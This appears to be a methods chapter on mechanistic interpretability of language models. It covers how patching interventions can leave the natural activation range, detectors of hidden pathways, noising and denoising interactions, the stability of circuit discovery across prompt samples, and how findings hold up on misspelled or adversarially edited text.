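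## Checking whether the perturbation broke the model's normal working

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. After a patch or an ablation, part of the network may hold a combination of values that no real input would produce, which may turn on neurons in later layers that normally stay off. If so, the change in output is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

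### A sketch with a decision boundary

Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, and the rest of the model computes:

score = x + 2 × max(0, y − 2)

The model outputs "A" if the score is positive and "B" otherwise. On natural inputs, y stays between −2 and 2, so the second term is always zero and only x affects the output. The line in the sketch is the decision boundary, which has "A" to its right and bends only above y = 2.

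```
  3     \   P
            \
  2             |
  1             |
  0         B   |   A
 -1             |
 -2             |
 -3             |   H
       -2  -1   0   1
```

| Point | x | y | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, a natural activation | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A, a natural activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H, an intervention on B | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| P, an intervention on B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

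H and P both fall outside the natural range, and both change the answer to "A". H does so by changing x, which the model uses, and its unusual value of y makes no difference. P leaves x unchanged and acts through a term that is zero on every natural input.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls departures like H harmless and departures like P "pernicious", and calls the unused term a hidden pathway. Whether P is a problem depends on the claim being tested. P is good evidence that changing y can change the answer, but bad evidence that the model uses y to decide.

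A departure from natural activations can also look harmless on the prompts tested but cause problems on others. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a patched activation gives the expected class until a separate context value passes 0.75. The output then switches to an unrelated class, which natural activations never produce at a context value that low.

### How often interventions leave the natural range

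Grant and colleagues prove that replacing individual coordinates of one activation with those of another almost always produces a point outside the natural range eventually. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. Among convex shapes, only a box whose sides line up with the axes avoids this problem.

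They also measured three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two groups' average activations.
- **Sparse autoencoders** rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and the reconstruction is imperfect.
- **Alignment search** (in full, distributed alignment search) uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space such that patching only along them changes the output as intended.

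All three methods produced activations that were further from natural ones than a matched natural sample was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since the measurement doesn't distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones.

The same patch can be sound on one input and misleading on another. In one of their worked examples, adding a mean difference flips two class-B activations to class A. One flips through a unit that natural class-A inputs also use, while the other flips only through a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

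As a partial remedy, they train alignment search with an added penalty, the counterfactual-latent loss. It penalises each patched activation's distance from the average of natural activations on inputs that have the properties the patch was meant to create. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On an artificial ten-class task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions worked better on classes left out of training.

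The penalty targets distance rather than hidden pathways, so in the sketch it would pull both H and P towards A. Grant and colleagues say that it lowers the risk without guaranteeing that hidden pathways are gone.

### The dormant-pathway illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a search for directions can find a hidden pathway. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, respectively.

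The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

- **Along the third unit**, the hidden values become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5.
- **Along the diagonal between the first two units**, they become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

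Both patches appear to transfer the input perfectly. In the second patch, the variation in the disconnected unit pushes the dormant unit to a value it never has on natural inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used alignment search to find a direction that encodes which name comes first, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

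| What they patched | Logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction left by the same kind of test | 127.5% |

The MLP direction has a far larger effect than the whole MLP, and it loses most of that effect when its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in such an MLP activation have no effect on the MLP's output.

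Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common but object to calling it an illusion. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. Makelov and colleagues defend the 46.7% by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three like this one would change the answer. Neither side thinks GPT-2 represents name order in this MLP.

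Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. For the third unit of the copying network, they calculate that only 20% of the effect survives. But this figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and then the full effect survives. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite.)

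The diagonal direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because the output of this tiny network depends on only one direction of its hidden layer. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where up to 768 directions of the MLP activation affect the output.

### Distance checks and their blind spots

The simplest check asks how far a patched activation is from natural ones. Mahalanobis distance measures this in standard deviations and allows for correlations:

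D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At both (2, 2) and (2, −2), each coordinate is 2 standard deviations from its mean, but the points' distances are 2.1 and 8.9 because the combination (2, −2) is very rare. A threshold of 3 would flag only (2, −2).

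In the sketch above, suppose x and y are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. H and P then have the same distance, √10 (about 3.2), so both exceed the threshold. A third intervention, at (−0.8, 2.5), has a distance of 2.6 and falls below it. But its score is −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, so it still changes the answer to "A", entirely through the hidden pathway.

Such misses are more likely in high dimensions. With 500 independent coordinates, a natural activation typically has a distance of about 22.4, give or take 0.7. Raising one coordinate from 1 to 5 standard deviations increases the distance to about 22.9, which is still within that range.

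*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. This rule would mislabel H as pernicious, because H's large effect comes through x. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation and recommends reading zero ablation alongside it, because zeros are off-distribution by construction.

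### Scoring detectors on planted pathways

Researchers usually can't score these detectors, because nobody knows which interventions on a real model succeeded for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created known cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

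Each planted unit switches on only when its input exceeds the highest level it reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the model's decisions on those prompts do not change. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to see which results depended on them. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the intended answer and that answer flipped with the pathways off.

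Individual neurons leave their usual range in three of the four kinds of pathway. In the fourth, called in-range, 128 neurons each stay within their usual range, and only their combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen also propose a detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution. It reruns the intervention with each later MLP neuron clamped to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. In the sketch, clamping the second term to zero would return P to "B" and leave H unchanged.

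The table gives the range of scores across models and tasks. Each score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen success produced by the wrong mechanism above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Neurons leave their range | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
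| Grant and colleagues' test: add the off-distribution part to natural activations | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamp later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Move later activations towards similar natural ones, then clamp | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour distance often did worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest this happens because a small perturbation can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

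The high scores for clamping are less impressive than they look because, for some planted units, clamping is almost the same operation as the one that defines the right label. Liu and Chen treat the first column as a sanity check. The in-range column is the harder test, and no detector was reliable on it across all models.

Alignment search readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways involved neurons leaving their range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, the only model where this was tested, a penalty for unnatural later activations cut that share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94% to 98% without the penalty to 87% to 89% with it.

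In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was alignment search when Liu and Chen prevented it from using the direction it would normally find. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task relied on such neurons. These 49 successes are only candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism.

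In a control using models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in which neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which neurons stayed within it. The low figure of 0.8% is therefore good evidence that these tasks don't involve hidden pathways that push neurons out of range, but almost no evidence against hidden pathways that keep them in range.

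### Interaction effects

Even without a hidden pathway, a patching effect may not belong to the patched component alone. Suppose the output is m × b, where m is the component and b is the rest of the model. In the clean run m = 3 and b = 4, and in the corrupted run m = 1 and b = 2. Patching also produces the two mixed cases:

| | Rest clean (b = 4) | Rest corrupted (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean (m = 3) | 12 | 6 |
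| Component corrupted (m = 1) | 4 | 2 |

Corrupting the component in the clean run lowers the output by 12 − 4 = 8. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the output by 6 − 2 = 4. The component changes by 2 both times, but the model multiplies that change by 4 in the clean run and by 2 in the corrupted run.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that this gap always has the same form. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

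interaction = 12 − 6 − 4 + 2 = 4

Suppose the output is the product mb, where m is the component's value and b is the value of everything else, and let m′ and b′ be the corrupted values. The noising effect is then (m − m′)b and the denoising effect is (m − m′)b′. The interaction is the difference between them, (m − m′)(b − b′), so it grows with both the change in the component and the change in everything else. In a real model, the size of the interaction is at most the product of the sizes of these two changes and the maximum curvature of the later computation. If the later computation only adds its inputs, the interaction is zero.

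This predicts that patching results will depend more on the method when perturbations are strong. If the corruption were a tenth as strong, m would fall from 3 to 2.8 and b from 4 to 3.8. The noising effect would be 0.8 and the interaction 0.04, or 5% of the effect instead of 50%. Getting this reduction requires a milder change to the input, because moving only the patched activation part of the way shrinks the effect and the interaction in a product by the same proportion.

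The results fit the prediction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by noising and by denoising. On the indirect object task, the two rankings correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, and at 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. On an agreement task where the edit changed one word from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.996. With the more disruptive edits, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in larger models.

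But a milder perturbation is not always better. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, and noising with this swap ranked none of the published circuit's four induction heads in the top 26. With unrelated names, one of those heads ranked second.

The interaction can also hide a component's effect. With unrelated names, restoring name mover head 9.9 in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. The interaction was −2.281, so corrupting the head in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth by noising.

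Groups of components also interact. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it toward the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. A faithfulness score includes such interactions, so results for single heads may not predict the score.

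Benchmarks built from compiled models can miss this problem. In 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component.

### Checks to run

1. **Measure the distance from natural activations**, and compare it with the distance between two natural samples. A small distance rules out a gross departure but not a hidden pathway. A large one doesn't establish that a hidden pathway exists.
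2. **For a learned direction, also patch the whole component**, then patch only the part of the direction that later computation uses. If the direction has a much larger effect than the whole component and loses most of it in the second test, suspect a dormant pathway. Testing on fresh prompts guards against a direction that fits only its training examples.
3. **Clamp later neurons to their natural range and rerun.** If the answer survives, it didn't depend on the clamped neurons leaving that range. It may still depend on an unnatural combination, or on attention heads and token positions that the clamp didn't cover. If the answer disappears, the intervention needs a closer look, because later layers may also have reacted to the clamping itself.
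4. **Plant a pathway and repeat the clamping check.** This gives its detection rate for that kind of pathway in that model. It can't show how often such pathways occur naturally.
5. **Patch in both directions and calculate the interaction.** A value near zero on each prompt means that the component's effect hardly depends on whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted. It doesn't rule out interactions within a group, which require patching the group together.
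6. **Repeat with a milder edit and in other contexts.** An effect that persists is less likely to come from the size of the perturbation. One that vanishes may belong to a component that the milder edit cannot reveal, and no finite set of contexts can rule out a change that appears only in an untested one.

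## Repeating circuit discovery on resampled and rephrased prompts

Circuits found with the same perturbation may differ when the prompts differ, so a researcher has to measure that variation before attributing a difference between circuits to the perturbation. For example, a circuit found using noise might overlap by only half with one found using token replacement, but two runs with the same perturbation and different prompts may overlap just as little.

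### How EAP-IG scores an edge

Most of the evidence on this variation comes from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), one of the two scoring methods that Li and Subramani used. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges (connections between components) on every prompt takes too long, so researchers estimate the effects instead.

Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations and multiplies it by a gradient, which measures how fast the output score changes as the activation changes. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges together. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays the same between the two activations. EAP-IG therefore moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

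edge score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × average gradient along the path

An activation is a list of numbers, so the method does this for each number and adds up the results. It then averages each edge's score over all prompts and keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a correction called CEAP. It multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, because activations don't always change at a steady rate. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first half of the path and by 1 in the second. If the output rises one for one with the activation in the first half and then stays flat, the true effect is 3.

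| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, gradient from the corrupted end | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| EAP, gradient from the clean end | 4 × 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG | 4 × ½ | 2 |
| CEAP | 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 | 3 |

Taking more steps would not help EAP-IG here, because the average gradient would still be ½. If a second activation raises the output steadily by 2.5, both methods score it at 2.5, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks it above the first activation and CEAP ranks it below. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always gets this order right when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG does not always do so.

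### A circuit as a statistical estimate

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats an edge's importance as its average effect over every prompt that could express the behaviour. A researcher has only a sample of those prompts, so the estimated importance and the circuit built from it both have sampling error.

They first measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean. The average can still be reliable, because when the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts leaves a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But even small errors can change which edges make the cutoff, since edges just above and just below it have nearly equal scores.

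Méloux and colleagues then reran the whole EAP-IG procedure on 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts (drawn with replacement), on new prompt sets generated from the same source, and on paraphrased prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and the tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement, and completing a year with a larger number ("greater-than").

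The average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for fresh prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The averages cover different sets of cases because the paraphrase test left out subject–verb agreement. On that task, GPT-2 small's circuit had only one edge, so its perfect overlap means little. The table covers only the cases that all three tests share.

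| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives rewording better than resampling. But I would expect the first two columns to be close, since a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh prompts.

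Llama's IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15% with fresh prompts, so the two prompt sets probably differed in some other way. The table supports the claim that overlap can be low better than it supports the claim that resampling matters more than rewording.

Changing the method's settings on fixed prompts also had large effects. On greater-than, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama Instruct. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges, but both circuits matched the full model on about 80% of prompts. The difference in size explains some of the low overlap, which would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

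Méloux and colleagues ran circuit discovery 330 times on GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once, and only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit. About half of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%. This suggests a small stable core of edges, with the rest varying between runs.

The circuits found in GPT-2 small also changed with the strength of the perturbation. Across nine levels of Gaussian noise, from 0.01 to 5, their overlap was most erratic at around 0.2. A study that lets the noise level vary between runs would therefore mix the effect of the noise level with the effect of the prompts.

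Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap between circuits and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Two circuits of the same size reach that threshold when they share about 89% of their edges. Across the eight combinations of model and task they tested, only one circuit met this standard, and it had a single edge.

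### Templates and estimation error

A set of prompts often mixes several templates, or sentence patterns. If each template uses different edges, changing the mix will change the circuit, however accurate the scores are. Wu and colleagues use two experiments to separate this effect from estimation error.

In the first experiment, they held the template fixed, drew four sets of 1,000 prompts, and found a circuit for each set. Across two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. Since only the scoring method changed, the improvement shows that some of the instability under EAP-IG was estimation error.

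In the second, they ran circuit discovery separately on each of 1,000 prompts from mixed templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Estimation error can't explain this split, because it would have scattered the circuits within each group too.

The templates differ in which noun the corrupted prompt changes, as well as in wording. One template pairs prompts like "The teacher from the cities" and "The teachers from the cities", changing the first noun. Another pairs prompts like "The teachers that the pilot" and "The teachers that the pilots", changing the last. The model has to carry the subject's number forward to the final position in the first pair, but in the second it is already there. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of token to corrupt can change most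 of the heads that patching detects, so part of the split may come from the location of the edit rather than the wording.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They also tested models trained with most of their weights set to zero, to see whether this would force templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose, but for one task, overlap with unrelated tasks rose to a similar level, so the increase is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

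They also examined the extreme faithfulness scores that Miller and colleagues had seen on individual prompts. Fitting a separate circuit to each prompt did not remove them. For one prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. The worst scores came from prompts where the full model's effect was near zero, and on those prompts the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than on others. Comparisons of individual prompts should therefore report the raw gap as well as the faithfulness ratio.

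### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing only how common the input words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control that mixed all four. Three draws of prompts for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

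They found the circuits with ACDC, which removes an edge if replacing its activation with the corrupted value barely changes the output. To test what the differences between circuits did, they started from a core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
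|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Changing the band lowered the overlap between circuits by at most 0.032. This effect is statistically reliable but much smaller than the variation between draws from the same band. Edges labelled as specific to one band helped the other bands nearly as much. However, someone who compared only one circuit per band in the largest model would see an overlap of 0.366 and might infer that the model uses separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

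Three further tests support the claim that the circuits carry out the same computation:

- **A shared core.** In every model above 70M, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the all-condition core and the full circuit. The stricter core kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, probably because each run had picked a different one of several equivalent routes.
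- **Swapped activations.** Copying the residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another made the model output the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time in models above 70M, whether or not the bands matched. The best layers were mostly near the end of the network, so this shows that the bands represent the answer alike more than that they compute it alike.
- **A positive control.** Small transformers learned two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorized pairing, with a cue to say which applied. Separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components in six models. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

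In Pythia-1.4B, the equivalence was weaker in one direction. Circuits from the rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained more of the other circuits' edges, which is how Bayat Makou and colleagues explain the difference.

They also attribute the small own-band advantage in the table to resample ablation, because the advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. That explanation is doubtful for the three largest models. Zero ablation left them almost unable to do the task, and their own-band advantage was larger under mean ablation (5 to 7 points) than under resampling (2 to 3 points). The lack of significance under mean ablation doesn't show that the advantage was absent.

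A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Edges specific to one band were 94% to 99% as useful on the other bands. They were significantly more useful on their own band in only one of the five models, where the difference was 1.9 points.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a faithful circuit can combine largely unrelated mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, which list the objects in several boxes and have the model name the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on binding, and the one found from binding alone scored 0.12 on addition.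 A reader could not tell from the mixed circuit's scores that it covered two tasks. Mixing the tasks does not always produce a blended circuit. Plain EAP on the same mixture gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on binding.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They compared 136 pairs of prompt variants that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter, and tested each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts. They counted a circuit as failing if it did worse than the circuit found on those prompts by more than a noise margin.

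| Outcome | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap barely distinguished the first two outcomes. A one-way failure may mean only that one circuit contains the other, so the seven pairs in the last row are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. Even the failures may be overcounted, because the noise margin came only from resampling the test prompts. It omits the kind of variation between draws that Bayat Makou and colleagues measured, which would require finding the circuits again on new prompts.

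The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Changing word frequency preserved the sentence pattern and the copying rule, while many of Rai and colleagues' variants changed the structure of the problem. In one case, a circuit for finding the first of eight listed objects in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. The differences between Wu and colleagues' template groups resemble these structural changes, but the near-zero overlap between the groups does not establish separate computations without a transfer test like those in the two studies.

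Researchers who don't know in advance which prompts belong together can group them by their edge scores. Rai and colleagues clustered prompts that relied on similar edges and found a circuit for each cluster. For the seven pairs of prompt variants where neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants, and in four cases the new circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups of the same prompts showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven pairs. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so a cluster only suggests a shared mechanism, which still needs to be tested.

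### Measuring the spread from prompts and seeds

The following procedure gives a baseline for any later comparison of perturbations:

1. **Fix everything except the prompts.** This includes the perturbation and its strength, the scoring method, the output metric and the number of edges to keep. Circuits of different sizes can't overlap fully.
2. **Draw several independent prompt sets from one template and find a circuit from each.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five for models of a billion parameters or more. With a fast method such as EAP-IG, 100 bootstrap samples are also practical. ACDC is much slower, and the 75 circuits above took about 736 GPU-hours.
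3. **Rerun on the same prompts with new random seeds.** This matters if the method draws random noise or picks replacement prompts at random. EAP-IG on fixed pairs of prompts involves no such choice, so its seed spread should be essentially zero.
4. **Repeat for other templates.** Keep overlaps within a template separate from overlaps between templates. If the second are much lower, report a circuit per template instead of averaging them together.
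5. **Compare the overlaps with chance.** Two random circuits that each keep a share p of the edges overlap by about p / (2 − p). That is 0.18 for circuits with 31% of the edges, as in Pythia-70M, and 0.01 for circuits with 3%, as in Pythia-1.4B.
6. **Test each circuit on the other prompt sets.** Record how far it falls short of the circuit found on those prompts. This gives a spread for function as well as structure.
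7. **Set the bar for a perturbation effect.** Suppose circuits from different prompt sets overlap by 0.60 on average under one perturbation and 0.62 under another. If circuits from different prompt sets and different perturbations overlap by 0.59, the change of perturbation has added almost nothing. An overlap of 0.30 would be a structural effect, and a matching drop in the transfer test would make it a functional one. Five circuits give ten pairs, but the pairs share circuits, so any confidence interval should come from resampling the prompt sets and not the pairs.

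## Testing findings on misspelled, shuffled and adversarial inputs

The resampled and rephrased prompts in the previous section were all fluent text. Real inputs can also contain typing errors, letters misread by scanners, and words that attackers chose to confuse the model. A claim about a layer, a head or a learned feature may hold on clean text but fail on some or all of these inputs.

### How severe an edit is

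Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six kinds of edit to 300 passages of text and ran the edited passages through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives results for GPT-2 small at a 30% edit rate. The middle column shows how much the model's continuation differs from the one it gives on clean text, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Loss is the average penalty per token for poor predictions, and was 3.92 on clean text.

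| Edit | Change in generated text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 6.02 |

Character edits changed the generated text most, but token swaps raised the loss most. The two measures therefore rank the edits differently, and a test plan that matches perturbations on severity has to specify which measure it uses.

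The loss for token swaps may be high because it includes the altered tokens themselves. The average loss on a token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 is about 10.8 (ln 50,257), however good the model is. A random character comes from a set of fewer than 100, so the average loss on it need not exceed about 4.6. This would also explain why the loss under character edits fell from 7.2 to 6.7 when the rate rose from 30% to 50%.

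The rates aren't comparable either. A 30% rate means 30% of characters for the first two edits and 30% of words or tokens for most of the others. At a 30% character rate, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so roughly five in six such words are damaged.

Comparing models on perturbed text also requires their scores on clean text. After 5% of tokens were swapped, the GPT-2 models' average loss was 0.44 higher than the Qwen models'. But it was already 0.59 higher on clean text, so the swaps raised the Qwen models' loss slightly more.

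Chan and colleagues used a better control for adversarial edits. They replaced tokens with ones chosen to raise the loss and, for comparison, put random tokens in the same positions. At a 30% replacement rate, GPT-2 small's loss was 11.0 with the chosen tokens and 8.5 with the random ones. The chosen tokens also changed the generated text more, and both differences appeared in all six models. Because the positions match, the extra damage must come from the choice of tokens, not their number or position.

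### Claims about attention heads

Chan and colleagues also scored each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on how strongly it acts as an induction head, a duplicate-token head or a previous-token head. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier occurrence itself, and a previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. The researchers then correlated these scores with how much more spread out each head's attention became at a 30% edit rate.

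| Edit | Induction | Duplicate-token | Previous-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.271 | 0.016 | −0.217 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.312 | −0.005 | −0.221 |
| Random tokens | 0.571 | 0.218 | −0.467 |
| Random words | 0.503 | 0.182 | −0.359 |
| Synonyms | 0.329 | 0.169 | −0.195 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.609 | 0.559 | −0.670 |

Damaged text spreads out the attention of induction heads under all six edits, though the largest effect is more than twice the smallest. For duplicate-token heads, the finding depends on the edit, with a strong relation under shuffling and none under typos.

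These correlations don't show that a head's role causes the change in its attention. Chan and colleagues found that they varied a lot from layer to layer, so some of the pattern may reflect where each kind of head is in the network.

Patching could give causal evidence, but it was possible for only two of the six edits, random tokens and shuffling, because only these always leave the number of tokens unchanged. A misspelled word usually breaks into more tokens than the correct one, and a synonym may have more or fewer tokens than the word it replaces.

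For the two edits that allowed patching, heads that tend to copy the token they attend to restored more of the clean behaviour. The correlation between copying score and recovered loss was 0.736 for random tokens and 0.603 for shuffling, and it remained positive after controlling for each head's layer and the size of its weights. It is unknown whether this holds for typos, which are far more common in real text than shuffled tokens.

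### Three meanings of "the responsible layer"

When a typo makes a model fail, people naturally ask which layer is responsible. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, point out that the question has three meanings, and measured each on maths word problems in five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters:

- **Sensitivity** is how far the edit moves a layer's activations, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and altered averages over all tokens.
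- **Causality** is the share of newly failed problems that the model gets right again when the researcher restores that layer's clean activations.
- **Repair** is the gain in accuracy on altered problems from training a small adapter, a set of added weights, on five layers around that one.

The identity patch tests whether the causal scores can be trusted by restoring the clean activations at every layer at once. This should bring back nearly all the clean answers, so a low recovery rate means that the patching procedure itself is unreliable on that model. Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3-8B (90%) met the 80% threshold, but Qwen2.5-7B (67%), Mistral (at most 65%) and Gemma-2-9B (60%) did not. Misaligned tokens are one possible cause of the low rates.

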